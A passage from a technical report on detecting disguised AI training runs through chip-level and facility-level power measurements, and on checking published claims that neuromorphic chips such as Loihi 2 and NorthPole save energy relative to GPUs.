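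The simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second, and to 32 per cent when the meter took readings quickly but averaged each over a full second.

Averaging does so much damage because it cancels out the swings. If power swings f times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the swing in the readings shrinks by a factor of

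|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When power use rises and falls once per second (1 Hz), half-second averages keep 64 per cent of the swing. One-second averages keep none of it, because each covers exactly one cycle. Hourly averages keep less than one part in 10,000 of a swing near 1 Hz, so a 10 MW swing would change the reading by less than 1 kW. Even that change would not reveal the rhythm, because thousands of cycles pass between readings.

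An hourly or monthly utility reading therefore can't show the rhythm, however accurate it is. If two sites each average 42 MW, one training and the other serving users, their monthly totals will be identical. Hourly readings might show that a site draws more power when people are awake, which would suggest that it serves users. But a flat load could be training, bulk inference or cryptocurrency mining.

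Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second because their program also used memory, traffic and slower changes in power. A facility meter measures only total power.

Grid operators have some data that is much more frequent than utility bills. Chaudhary and colleagues use one-second readings from several substations to look for data centres whose loads move together, as they might if one training run were spread across them. Their index is the share of the variation that a single common pattern can explain. If every pair of N substations has the same correlation ρ, the index equals (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For three substations, the index is 0.33 when the loads are independent and 0.87 when their correlation is 0.8.

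In a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the index separated coordinated from independent loads well. However, the coordinated swings were assumed to last 10 to 30 seconds, far longer than the one-second cycle in Ko and Zhu's model. One-second readings could easily miss that faster cycle. Even a clear match would show only that the sites were coordinated, not that they were training a model.

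The meter's position matters as well as its speed. Large swings in power use can disturb the grid, so engineers are developing equipment such as *EasyRider* to smooth them out. A meter on the grid side of such equipment might record an almost flat load, so inspectors would need a second meter between the equipment and the chips.

### How well the methods detect disguised training

The studies also tested whether operators could make training look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise. Their program recognised all of them after learning from examples, and its detection rate averaged 92 per cent on families it hadn't seen. Two families were designed using knowledge of how the program worked. When they were unseen, the program caught one 43 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any family, and the other 87 per cent. Disguised training was easier to catch when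 it ran on several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 power recordings of training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, their program learned from the other three and then looked for training under that one. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a test for the dip in power from the optimiser update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

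Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows containing disguised training. But the corpus left out the kind of disguise that worked best in the other two chip studies, and nobody adapted the disguises to beat this monitor.

In the facility simulation, the most effective disguise reduced detection to 27 per cent of five-minute windows. Inspectors could watch for much longer, so the researchers also combined the evidence from a whole day. For each window, the program estimates p, the chance that permitted work would score at least as high. It converts p into a factor of 1/(2√p), multiplies the factors, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

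A window with a p of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough to take it past 1,000. For permitted work, the factor averages about 1. If the windows are also independent, the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. With this rule, the program detected 87 per cent of the runs with the hardest disguise within a day. Longer monitoring would probably not have detected most of the rest.

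The table compares the four methods. Its last column gives the detection rate for the hardest disguise in each study, so these rates can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Meter position | Readings per second | What inspectors must trust | Test | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 | The chip's sensors and the software that reads them | Nine GPU types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
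| Gargiulo and Kulp | Chip's supply cables | 10 million | Their own probe | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra test |
| Kimpson | Chip's supply cables | 200,000 | Their own probe and the reference recordings | One H200, one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Facility's supply | At least 2 | Their own meter | Simulation | 96–100% of runs | 27% of windows, 87% of runs in a day |

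Built-in sensors need no new equipment, but an operator who controls the software could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware protects the sensors, signs the readings and prevents changes to the monitoring program. An external probe avoids most of these problems but requires physical access to each chip.

Combining meters would help detect disguised runs. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power readings with those of a plug-in meter. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary work but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised runs, an increase the chip's own sensors couldn't measure.

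The facility meter would be the most practical to deploy, but the evidence that it works is the weakest. The researchers plan to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment. The detection rates for whole facilities are predictions until someone takes those measurements.

### Transfer to other chips

A program that recognises training on one kind of chip may fail on another. Rahman and Tajdari built a program from one data-centre GPU's power readings, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time on a different data-centre GPU. When they built it from a consumer GPU's readings, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50 per cent, no better than chance.

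Using data from several types of GPU largely solved this problem. A program built with data from eight types was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. But all nine came from Nvidia and had the same nine sensors, so the result doesn't show that the program would work on chips from Google or Huawei.

Changing the workload can cause classification errors even if the chip stays the same. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published programs to new recordings from an H200. One detected all three hidden training runs but also classified every recording of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. Kimpson's equipment had a different sampling rate, which may explain part of the failure. Inspectors would face the same kinds of differences between sites.

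### What neuromorphic chips might look like to a meter

There appears to be no published power trace comparing training with inference on a neuromorphic chip. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on what outsiders could learn from such chips' power use. They consider it plausible that spikes leave recognisable traces, but most of the evidence comes from simulations, and measurements on manufactured chips "remain limited".

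*Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) simulated a chip that computes inside its memory. The simulated power traces showed when each part of the chip started work and how long it ran, which was enough to work out much of the neural network's structure. The simulation covered only inference, and nobody has confirmed the result on a real chip of this kind.

Researchers have measured the power of real neuromorphic systems but usually publish averages. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) reports that a system of many Loihi chips, the predecessors of Loihi 2, drew 258 watts at the plug while answering search queries. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) describes Loihi systems whose voltage regulators report power, and gives figures for steady operation. Recording a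 trace of power over time therefore seems feasible, at least at the rate those regulators report it.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from Renner, Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware*. They trained a small network on a Loihi system to recognise handwritten digits. Above its background consumption, the system used an average of 0.4 watts while learning from each image (0.592 millijoules over 1.48 milliseconds). A simplified network that only did inference used about 0.015 watts (0.00249 millijoules over 0.169 milliseconds). Training drew 27 times as much power above the background, mostly because of the chip's learning circuits.

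That difference would be obvious to someone who knew how many chips were running, but a meter for a whole site couldn't distinguish one chip learning from 27 doing inference. The timing of power use might be more useful. The network repeated a fixed sequence of 12 steps for each image and changed its parameters only at certain steps, so its power use may well have risen and fallen almost 700 times a second. This is an inference from the design, because Renner and colleagues published only averages. A probe on the chip's power supply might detect this pattern, but a facility meter taking a few readings a second would not.

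It is also only an inference that larger event-driven systems would lack the one-second rhythm. In ordinary training, the rhythm comes from many chips stopping together to combine their results, not from the kind of arithmetic they do. Neuromorphic chips that trained a model in the same way would have to stop too, and the pauses might stand out more if inactive circuits used very little power. But if each chip learned only from the signals that reached it, the chips wouldn't need to stop together, and the site might have no common rhythm.

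Comparison with declared work would probably be the easiest method to adapt, because inspectors would need examples of neuromorphic training only to test the monitor, not to build it. But they would need access to the chips to record the permitted work, so the method wouldn't help with an undeclared neuromorphic system.

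## Checking a claim that neuromorphic hardware saves energy

An undeclared neuromorphic system would distort a monitor's estimate of compute only if it did much more work per joule than ordinary chips. Published estimates of the efficiency factor, k, range from about a quarter (the new system uses four times as much energy for the same work) to about 200. Much of that range reflects the researchers' choice of comparison rather than differences in the hardware.

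### Where the savings could come from

Neuromorphic chips can save energy in five ways, some of which GPUs also use.

The best-known way neuromorphic hardware saves energy is by skipping inactive units. If a fifth of the units are active, an event-driven chip performs a fifth of the operations and doesn't have to fetch the parameters for the rest. Nvidia's GPUs can skip the zeros from inactive units only when they fall in a regular pattern, which at most doubles the GPUs' speed. But *Sustainable AI* (2025) points out that other conventional AI hardware is often designed to skip irregular zeros too.

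Spikes also let a chip replace multiplications with additions. A spike is either there or not, so the chip only has to add up the parameters of the units that spiked. GPUs don't benefit from this, because their matrix circuits multiply and add in one step. The saving is smaller when the numbers have few bits, since multiplying them takes little energy.

Low precision saves energy on any chip, including GPUs, so comparing a 4-bit neuromorphic chip with a 16-bit GPU overstates the saving from the neuromorphic design.

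Putting memory beside the processing reduces the energy spent on moving data, which can be far more than the arithmetic takes. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses figures of about 1,300 pJ for reading 64 bits from separate memory and 0.05 pJ for an addition. GPUs can't hold a large model in on-chip memory, but they can fetch a parameter once and use it for a whole batch of requests. In a batch of 64, this reduces the energy per request for fetching the parameter to a sixty-fourth.

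GPUs can't use analogue arithmetic. Combining currents in a wire adds them using very little energy, but other circuits then have to convert the total back into a digital signal. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) simulates a small analogue design that uses 12.7 times less energy per spike than a digital one. In the analogue design, accumulating the current takes 36 per cent of the energy, and checking whether the total has crossed the threshold takes 62 per cent. Everything else, including the memory components, takes 2 per cent, so improving those components would save almost nothing more.

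### The standard estimate

Most researchers who design spiking networks don't have a neuromorphic chip to run them on, so they estimate energy use by counting operations and multiplying by an energy per operation. The per-operation figures usually come from a 2014 paper by the engineer Mark Horowitz. On a chip with 45-nanometre circuits, a 32-bit multiply-add takes 4.6 picojoules and an addition takes 0.9 picojoules. *The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) calls this framework standard.

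Suppose that an ordinary network needs N multiply-adds. A spiking network of the same shape runs for T time steps, and a fraction s of its units spike in each. The estimates are

- Ordinary network: N × 4.6 pJ
- Spiking network: N × T × s × 0.9 pJ
- k = 4.6 ÷ (0.9 × T × s) ≈ 5.1 ÷ (T × s)

With four time steps and 20 per cent activity, T × s is 0.8 and k is 6.4. The advantage disappears when T × s reaches about 5.1. Since s can't exceed 1, the formula always shows an advantage for a network with five or fewer steps, even if every unit spikes at every step and the chip has nothing to skip.

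The 4.6 pJ figure is also out of date. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate uses about 0.7 pJ per operation, or 1.4 pJ per multiply-add, counting the whole chip's energy use. The formula's figure for the ordinary network is more than three times as high, though it covers only arithmetic.

The estimated saving depends heavily on the energy assumed for an addition. *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation for Remote Sensing with Spiking Neural Network* (2024) uses 0.1 pJ, the figure for adding 32-bit integers, but compares it with floating-point multiply-adds. This raises the energy ratio per operation from 5 to 46, even before counting the operations the spiking network skips. The paper reports a saving of about two orders of magnitude.

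*Efficient and Robust Spiking Neural Networks for sEMG-Based Muscle Fatigue Detection* (2026) reports energy savings of 52 to 202 times. Its figure for the ordinary network, 96.85 nanojoules (nJ), matches the 45 nm, 32-bit energy estimates for 21,024 multiplications and 161 additions. For the spiking networks, however, it uses 3-bit and 4-bit additions on a 22 nm chip, which take 55 to 77 times less energy than the standard estimate of 0.9 pJ per addition. It also simulates a 4-bit version on a neuromorphic chip, including memory, control and leakage, and gets 19.55 nJ. Compared with the same outdated 96.85 nJ baseline, k is only 5.

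Real neuromorphic chips also use more than 0.9 pJ. *Hybrid SNN-ANN* (2021) cites a survey of chips that used 2.8 to 360 pJ per synaptic operation, the work one spike causes at one connection. In the example with four steps and 20 per cent activity, 2.8 pJ would reduce k from 6.4 to 2, and at 360 pJ the spiking network would use 63 times as much energy as the ordinary one. This comparison is probably too harsh on the spiking network, because the chip figures likely include memory and communication, while the 4.6 pJ figure doesn't.

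Some papers acknowledge these limits. *SpikeAD* (2026), for example, uses the standard figures but warns that they leave out memory, data movement, routing and control, and that the result isn't a measurement of power.

### Adding memory traffic and idle power

Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, include memory access in the energy of each operation. They assume that a multiplication takes as much energy as four additions and that reading or writing a number takes as much as five. A multiply-add with its four memory accesses then uses as much energy as 25 additions (4 + 1 + 4×5), and a spiking addition with its three accesses uses as much as 16 (1 + 3×5). The advantage per operation falls from a factor of 5 to about 1.6. In the same example, k falls from 6.4 to about 2, and the advantage disappears at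 39 per cent activity.

Even this leaves out a use of energy that ordinary networks don't have. A spiking unit has to keep its running total from one time step to the next, so the chip reads and writes that total at every step, whether or not the unit spikes. For this reason, *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) concludes that a chip without multiplications isn't necessarily more efficient. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that synaptic operations account for only 1 per cent of the energy of one spiking image network. If so, additions that used no energy at all would save 1 per cent. Any large saving would have to come from fewer spikes, which also means fewer memory accesses.

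Yan and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They pair each spiking network with an ordinary "twin" that can express the same information. A unit that spikes at most once per time step conveys one of T + 1 values over T steps. An ordinary unit can convey the same value as a single number of log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, so 3 time steps correspond to a 2-bit number and 15 steps to a 4-bit number. Both networks run on similar digital chips with memory beside the processing, and both can skip zeros.

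In this model, a spiking network with three time steps and 8-bit parameters saves energy only if fewer than 8.2 per cent of its units spike at each step. With five steps and 4-bit parameters, the limit is 5.7 per cent. The network with four steps and 20 per cent activity would therefore use more energy than its twin. The main reason is that each spike travels separately, with its own address and routing. Yan and colleagues put the energy for this at 3 pJ per bit, based on Intel's first Loihi chip, compared with 0.25 pJ per bit for numbers sent in a steady stream.

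Language models do worse because around a third of their units are active at each step, too many for skipping to help. The chip uses less energy if it sends every unit's output at every step, which means T one-bit messages per unit instead of one short number. The energy ratio is then roughly T ÷ log₂(T + 1), with the logarithm rounded up. For a spiking version of the open language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 15 time steps, the ratio is 15/4, or 3.75. The full model gives 3.8, so k is about 0.26.

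These results depend heavily on how much energy it takes to move a spike. If moving spikes took no more energy per bit than moving data in a steady stream, the spiking version would use less energy in all 12 image-recognition cases that Yan and colleagues modelled, instead of in one. Limiting each unit to at most one spike would also help, making the spiking version use less energy in seven of the 12. Kranzlmüller and colleagues are more optimistic about spiking networks for data that arrives over time, such as sensor readings, and find that ordinary networks do better only under certain conditions. But they compare the most that each network could express in theory, and in their tests on random networks, the ordinary ones gained expressive power much faster as they grew wider.

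A neuromorphic chip could still use less energy than a GPU even if its k against a twin is below 1. The twin runs on a specialised chip too, so the comparison isolates the effect of spikes. A chip like IBM's NorthPole, which doesn't use spikes, could use less energy than a GPU even if spikes saved nothing.

An advantage that passes these checks can still disappear once idle power is counted. Suppose that a GPU uses 64 millijoules (mJ) per image, everything included, and that a spiking chip's active circuits use 10 mJ, so k, the ratio of the two, is 6.4. If the spiking chip also draws 1 watt whenever it is on and processes 20 images a second, idle power adds 50 mJ per image and k falls to 1.07. At 200 images a second, idle power adds only 5 mJ per image and k is 4.3. A claim that leaves out idle power is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how busy the chip was.

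### Questions to ask about a claim

The first thing to check is whether anyone measured the energy. Words such as "theoretical" and "45 nm" usually indicate a calculation, but a figure described as "measured" may also be calculated. Yan and colleagues call their ratio for Llama 2 measured, although they calculated it by putting the network's activity into their energy model.

The next check is whether both systems did the same task equally well. In *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers*, Vogginger, Rostami and colleagues (2024) collected six published comparisons in which neuromorphic chips used between 3 and 150 times less energy than conventional ones. They consider the quality comparable in all six. But in the driving task that gave the 150-fold saving, the neuromorphic system's error was 40 per cent higher, and in another comparison they found no accuracy figure for the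 conventional chip.

The age and class of the comparison chip matter just as much. Two of the six studies used small computers made for robots and other devices, two used gaming GPUs, and only two used data-centre GPUs. Vogginger and colleagues argue that comparing a five-year-old neuromorphic chip with a new GPU is unfair. That is reasonable for judging a design, but a monitor needs to know what an operator would gain over the chips available now. If GPU efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, GPUs become 5.4 times as efficient in five years, so a neuromorphic chip with a k of 18 against a five-year-old GPU has a k of about 3 against a new one.

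Batch size can have a similar effect. All six comparisons gave the GPU one input at a time, which suits a camera on a robot but not a data centre with millions of users. In larger batches, a GPU uses less energy per input but the neuromorphic systems do not, so their advantage shrinks. In the comparison with the ratio of 3, the neuromorphic system also took about 90 times as long as the GPU, so an operator would need about 90 such systems to process as many inputs as one GPU in the same time.

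The measurement boundary should be the same for both systems and include everything the chip needs to work. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* measured energy at the wall socket, which covered the boards, network switch, power supplies and fans. Many published figures cover only the chip. Vogginger and colleagues note that large neuromorphic systems usually need ordinary processors to feed them data, and that these should count as well. The choice of boundary can change the result a lot. If the AI chips in a GB200 server used no energy and the rest of the server stayed the same, the server's k would still be only 2.9.

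Chips with memory beside their processing need enough of that memory to hold the whole model. Otherwise they have to fetch parameters from outside, which uses energy the design was meant to save. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which a language model with 3 billion parameters ran on 16 NorthPole cards, each with 192 megabytes of memory on the chip. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, about half the total memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,600 cards just for its parameters. The test also compared NorthPole with GPUs, but the numbers passing between units had 4 bits on NorthPole and 16 on the GPUs, so part of any difference in energy use comes from precision.

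The last check is whether the claim concerns training or inference. All six comparisons cover inference, as do the standard estimate and the model that Yan and colleagues built. Developers usually train spiking networks on GPUs or convert them from ordinary networks trained on GPUs. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) warns that on GPUs, spiking networks often take more time and energy than ordinary ones. A chip that saves energy only on inference doesn't change the energy needed to reach a training threshold.

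### How one result gives several values of k

*STEP* (2025), a set of tests for spiking versions of the transformer (the type of network behind most language models), shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It estimates the energy use of one spiking transformer and two ordinary ones of the same size, one with 32-bit numbers and the other quantised to use fewer bits. The table gives the spiking network's k in each case.

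| Compared with | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit transformer | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Quantised transformer | 1.4 | 0.96 |

Depending on the comparison, the same network therefore saves almost three quarters of the energy or uses slightly more. The difference in the bottom row comes from memory, because keeping running totals raises the spiking network's memory energy to 5.59 mJ, compared with 0.17 mJ for the quantised network.

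The choice of baseline matters even more for a larger model. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 into spiking form and estimated that it uses 0.67 joules for a fixed piece of work. By the same method, the original model uses 31.77 joules, so k is 47. A 4-bit version of the original uses 3.97 joules, and using that as the baseline reduces k to 5.9.

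Most of that factor of 5.9 comes from the assumed energy per operation. After adjusting for precision, Xu and colleagues count 0.86 trillion operations for the 4-bit model and 0.75 trillion for the spiking one, a difference of 15 per cent. The rest comes from assuming 4.6 pJ per operation for the 4-bit model and 0.9 pJ for the spiking one, which are figures for 32-bit arithmetic that neither model uses. They present their energy figures as theoretical estimates for comparing algorithms, and acknowledge that a real system's energy use also depends on data movement and control.

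The models in each comparison differ in quality, and neither value of k accounts for this. On a set of question-answering tests, the original model averaged 70.4 per cent, the spiking model 66.4 and the 4-bit model 59.7. The spiking model therefore scored four points lower than the original in the comparison that gave a k of 47, and almost seven points higher than the 4-bit model in the one that gave 5.9.

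For a monitor, the relevant comparison is with what the operator would otherwise use, which in a data centre is a current GPU running well-optimised software with low-precision numbers and large batches. This comparison also tends to give the lowest k.

### NeuroBench

Researchers used to report neuromorphic results in incompatible units, such as joules per inference or synaptic operations per second. Kashif and colleagues add that each group tended to choose tasks that suited its own design. In response, about a hundred researchers from universities and companies developed NeuroBench, a set of common tests and rules (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025, *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems*).

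NeuroBench has separate tracks for algorithms and complete systems. The algorithm track doesn't require neuromorphic hardware and has four tasks: learning new categories from a few examples, computer vision, working out movements from brain signals, and forecasting a chaotic system. For each task, researchers report accuracy, memory use, how many units are inactive, and the number of operations. For both ordinary and spiking networks, they count multiply-adds and additions separately and leave out those involving zeros.

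These rules would prevent some of the errors in the standard estimate, because they count an ordinary network's zeros as savings too and require accuracy to be reported alongside the operation counts. But the counts don't translate directly into joules. To measure energy, researchers need the system track, which sets out how to test the speed and energy use of real hardware on tasks ranging from standard machine learning to optimisation problems.

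NeuroBench, as published in 2025, lacked the tests relevant to compute thresholds. It had no benchmark for training a large language model or for thousands of chips working together, and it didn't measure a data centre's cooling and power losses. MLPerf, the industry's standard set of benchmarks for AI hardware, does include training on large clusters. In their survey, Vogginger and colleagues couldn't find suitable public results for IBM's TrueNorth chip or for any of the four commercial suppliers they considered. They recommend that neuromorphic developers submit results to both NeuroBench and MLPerf.

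### Why the brain's 20 watts isn't evidence

Articles about neuromorphic chips often begin with the fact that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Xu and colleagues do so, as does *Emerging tech* (Smolaks, 2025), a briefing for data-centre operators that puts the promised gains at two to three orders of magnitude for suitable work. The brain shows that a very capable system can physically run on little power, but not that a particular chip comes anywhere near that.

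An efficiency factor has to compare two systems on a task they perform equally well, and nobody has defined such a task for a brain and a data centre. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and uses far less than the brain's 20 watts, but that doesn't make it more efficient than a brain in general. Neuromorphic chips copy only a few of the brain's features, using ordinary transistors. The brain's low power use may depend just as much on its chemistry and structure, which the chips don't copy.

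*Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* (Ostrau, Klarhorst and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much energy several neuromorphic systems would need to simulate a whole brain. The systems were at least 10,000 times less efficient than a real brain. Some of that gap was due to old manufacturing processes, but Ostrau and colleagues expected a gap of 100 to 1,000 times to remain with modern ones.

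A newer system gives a similar result. Smolaks reports that a machine Intel built in 2024 has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses 2.6 kW. At the same power per neuron, a machine with as many neurons as the human brain, about 86 billion, would need roughly 190 kW. That is almost 10,000 times as much as the brain uses, and the machine's neurons would be much simpler and have far fewer connections.

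## Energy savings measured on neuromorphic systems so far

For language models, the best-documented comparison with a GPU that serves many users at once gives a k of 2.2. The larger factors in the table below come from estimates, companies' own claims, comparisons with GPUs that handle one request at a time, or much smaller tasks. None of the results is for training. The Jetson Orin Nano in several rows is Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices, and the L4 is its low-power card for inference in data centres.

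| System | Task and model size | Compared with | k | Basis | Measurement boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Writing text, 370 million parameters | Jetson, transformers of 400–500 million | 1.8–3.0 | Measured | Chips, without input and output layers |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Reading prompts, same model | Same | 1.2–4.8 | Measured | Same |
| Loihi 2, scaled up from one chip | Writing text, same model | Same | 10–17 | Estimated | Same |
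| Loihi 2, sparser model | Writing text, same size | Same | 10–12 | Estimated | Same |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | Writing text, 3 billion parameters | H100, one request at a time | 73 | NorthPole power measured, GPU power assumed | Cards |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | Same | L4, 64 requests at a time | 2.2 | Same | Cards |
| SpiNNcloud system | "Some applications" | Current GPUs | 78 | Company claim | Unclear |
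| Loihi systems | Inference and optimisation problems | CPUs and GPUs | 100 | Company claim | Unclear |
| Loihi 2 | Combining sensor data | GPU | 30 | Second-hand report | Unclear |
| Unnamed neuromorphic chip | Classifying images, small model | Nvidia GTX 1080 | 200 | Second-hand report | Unclear |
| Loihi 2 | Classifying tiny images, one pixel at a time | Jetson | About 1,000 | Measured | Unclear |

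### Loihi 2 and the tenfold figure

The measured language-model results for Loihi 2 come from Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Their 370-million-parameter model suits the chip's simple, low-precision arithmetic because nearly every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, so multiplications become additions and subtractions. The model also keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each new token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, as a transformer does. Its energy per token therefore doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

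Abreu and colleagues put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. The system generated 41.5 tokens a second and used 405 mJ per token. On a Jetson, two transformers of similar size generated 13 to 15 tokens a second and used between 719 and about 1,200 mJ per token. Abreu and colleagues call their results preliminary and summarise them as up to three times the throughput with half the energy.

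Even a k of 2 slightly overstates Loihi 2's efficiency. The test left out the layers that convert words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. The Loihi 2 model was also less accurate than the larger of the two transformers. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, it averaged 40 per cent in a GPU simulation, while the transformer averaged 51. Random guessing would score about 33.

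Other papers give a saving of ten times for the same model on the same kind of chip. That figure comes from an estimate that Abreu and colleagues made with a single chip. They measured the time and power that one block needed and scaled both up to 24 blocks. Because only one chip works at a time while the model writes, they calculated the total power as

active power of one chip + 24 × idle power per chip

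The estimate was 4.2 watts and 59 mJ per token. The real 24-chip system drew about 17 watts and ran at 58 per cent of the predicted speed, so it used almost seven times the estimated energy per token.

The tenfold figure appears in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the model and now includes Loihi 2 results from January 2025. Zhu and colleagues added 20 per cent to the one-chip estimate of 59 mJ because connecting the chips slowed each step by about that much. The result was 70.8 mJ, about a tenth of the Jetson's lowest figure. This correction accounts for the slowdown but not for the extra power that the 24-chip system drew. Xu and colleagues have since written that multi-chip Loihi 2 systems achieved the saving, without mentioning that it is based on an estimate.

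Abreu and colleagues expected further work to bring the 24-chip system close to the one-chip estimate. No such improvement had been published by August 2026, when *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still used 405 mJ as its measured baseline. Two members of that team had worked on both earlier papers.

Richter and colleagues trained the model to set small signals to zero, so that the chips could skip them. They then projected the speed-up with the formula

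speed-up = 1/(0.8 + 0.2c) × 1/r

Here r is the fraction of operations that remain, and c is the fraction of signals between chips that are nonzero. The 0.2 represents the time lost to communication. With r at 0.20 and c at 0.67, the model would generate tokens about 5.4 times as fast. If the power stayed the same, it would use 75 mJ per token.

They haven't run the sparser model on the chips, and its average score on the question sets fell from 41.9 to 39.7 per cent. Their headline saving of 16 times also depends on a favourable case. It matches their figures for reading a 500-token prompt, where the less efficient of the two transformers used 17.9 mJ per token on the Jetson and the projection for Loihi 2 is 1.1 mJ. For an 8,000-token prompt, the same transformer used 4.4 mJ per token, which makes k about 4.

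Abreu and colleagues also tested an H100, which used 14 to 25 times as much energy per generated token as Loihi 2. But their H100 ran very inefficiently, generating at most 23 tokens a second and using at least 5.5 joules for each. In an IBM test, an H100 serving one user generated 406 tokens a second with a model eight times as large, using about 1.7 joules per token. With 16 users at once, it used 0.21 joules per token, about half as much as Loihi 2 used for its much smaller model.

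Loihi 2 used 3.7 mJ per token to read a prompt, less than a hundredth of the energy it needed to write a token, because its chips can all work at once on successive tokens when reading. GPUs also read more efficiently than they write. With a 16,000-token prompt, the H100 used only 0.9 mJ per token to run the same model, a k of about 0.24. But that implies the H100 drew about 76 watts, which seems too low for a busy chip. An ordinary transformer on the same H100 used 3.8 mJ per token, so a k of about 1 may be more realistic.

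### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole tests are more relevant to data centres because they cover larger models and several users at once. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports the 16-card test that Kashif and colleagues describe, which ran a 3-billion-parameter model. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users and drew 672 watts, or about 24 mJ per token.

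The team ran the same model on four kinds of GPU. In the table, the energy per token is the GPU's assumed power divided by its speed.

| GPU | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Energy per token | NorthPole's k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 1,720 mJ | 73 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 209 mJ | 8.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 3,190 | 125 mJ | 5.3 |
| L40S | 64 | 3,002 | 117 mJ | 4.9 |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 52 mJ | 2.2 |

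NorthPole's advantage shrinks because larger batches make the GPUs more energy-efficient. But each user still waited less than one millisecond per token on NorthPole, compared with 46 milliseconds on the L4. The last row therefore understates the energy savings for an operator who needs very fast replies, though not for one who only wants to process as much text as possible.

Even the lower values may be too high. Appuswamy and colleagues couldn't measure the GPUs' power at each batch size, so they assumed a fixed figure for each GPU, such as 700 watts for the H100. They acknowledge that this may make the GPUs look less efficient than they are. The single-card tests of the H100 also stopped at 16 requests. At that batch size, the H100 still produced tokens for each user four times as fast as the A100 did with 64 requests, so a larger batch would probably have lowered its energy per token.

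A year later, IBM measured complete servers. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 84 cards in six servers. It matched the original model's accuracy, averaging 56.8 per cent on 19 tests compared with the original's 56.4. The servers drew 10.0 kW, less than half of it for the cards. Each server used 615 watts even when idle, and the fans also drew power.

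The rest of the server therefore used roughly 65 watts per card. If the rest of an L4 server used as much per card, k in the earlier comparison would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6.

DeBole and colleagues don't compare the larger system with GPUs, but their results allow a rough estimate. Including the time spent reading prompts, the system generated 9,552 tokens a second, at about 1.05 joules each. If an H100 serving 16 users slowed down in proportion to model size, it would generate about 1,250 tokens a second. At 0.96 kW per chip, the average that Newkirk and colleagues found for H100 servers during training, that is about 0.77 joules per token. NorthPole's k would be about 0.7. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it gives no reason to expect a large saving for a whole data centre.

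### Claims for other large systems

The largest Loihi machine is Hala Point, which Intel built in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws 2.6 kW. Intel reports early results of up to 15 trillion operations per joule for neural networks. An H100 peaks at about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, counting only the chip's power, so Hala Point appears to be about five times as efficient.

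However, Intel's figure relies on networks in which as few as one in ten of the possible connections exist. If the figure includes operations the chips skip, the chips perform far fewer than 15 trillion. Most language models don't have so many missing connections, and even in the model Abreu and colleagues chose, only 35 per cent of the parameters are zero.

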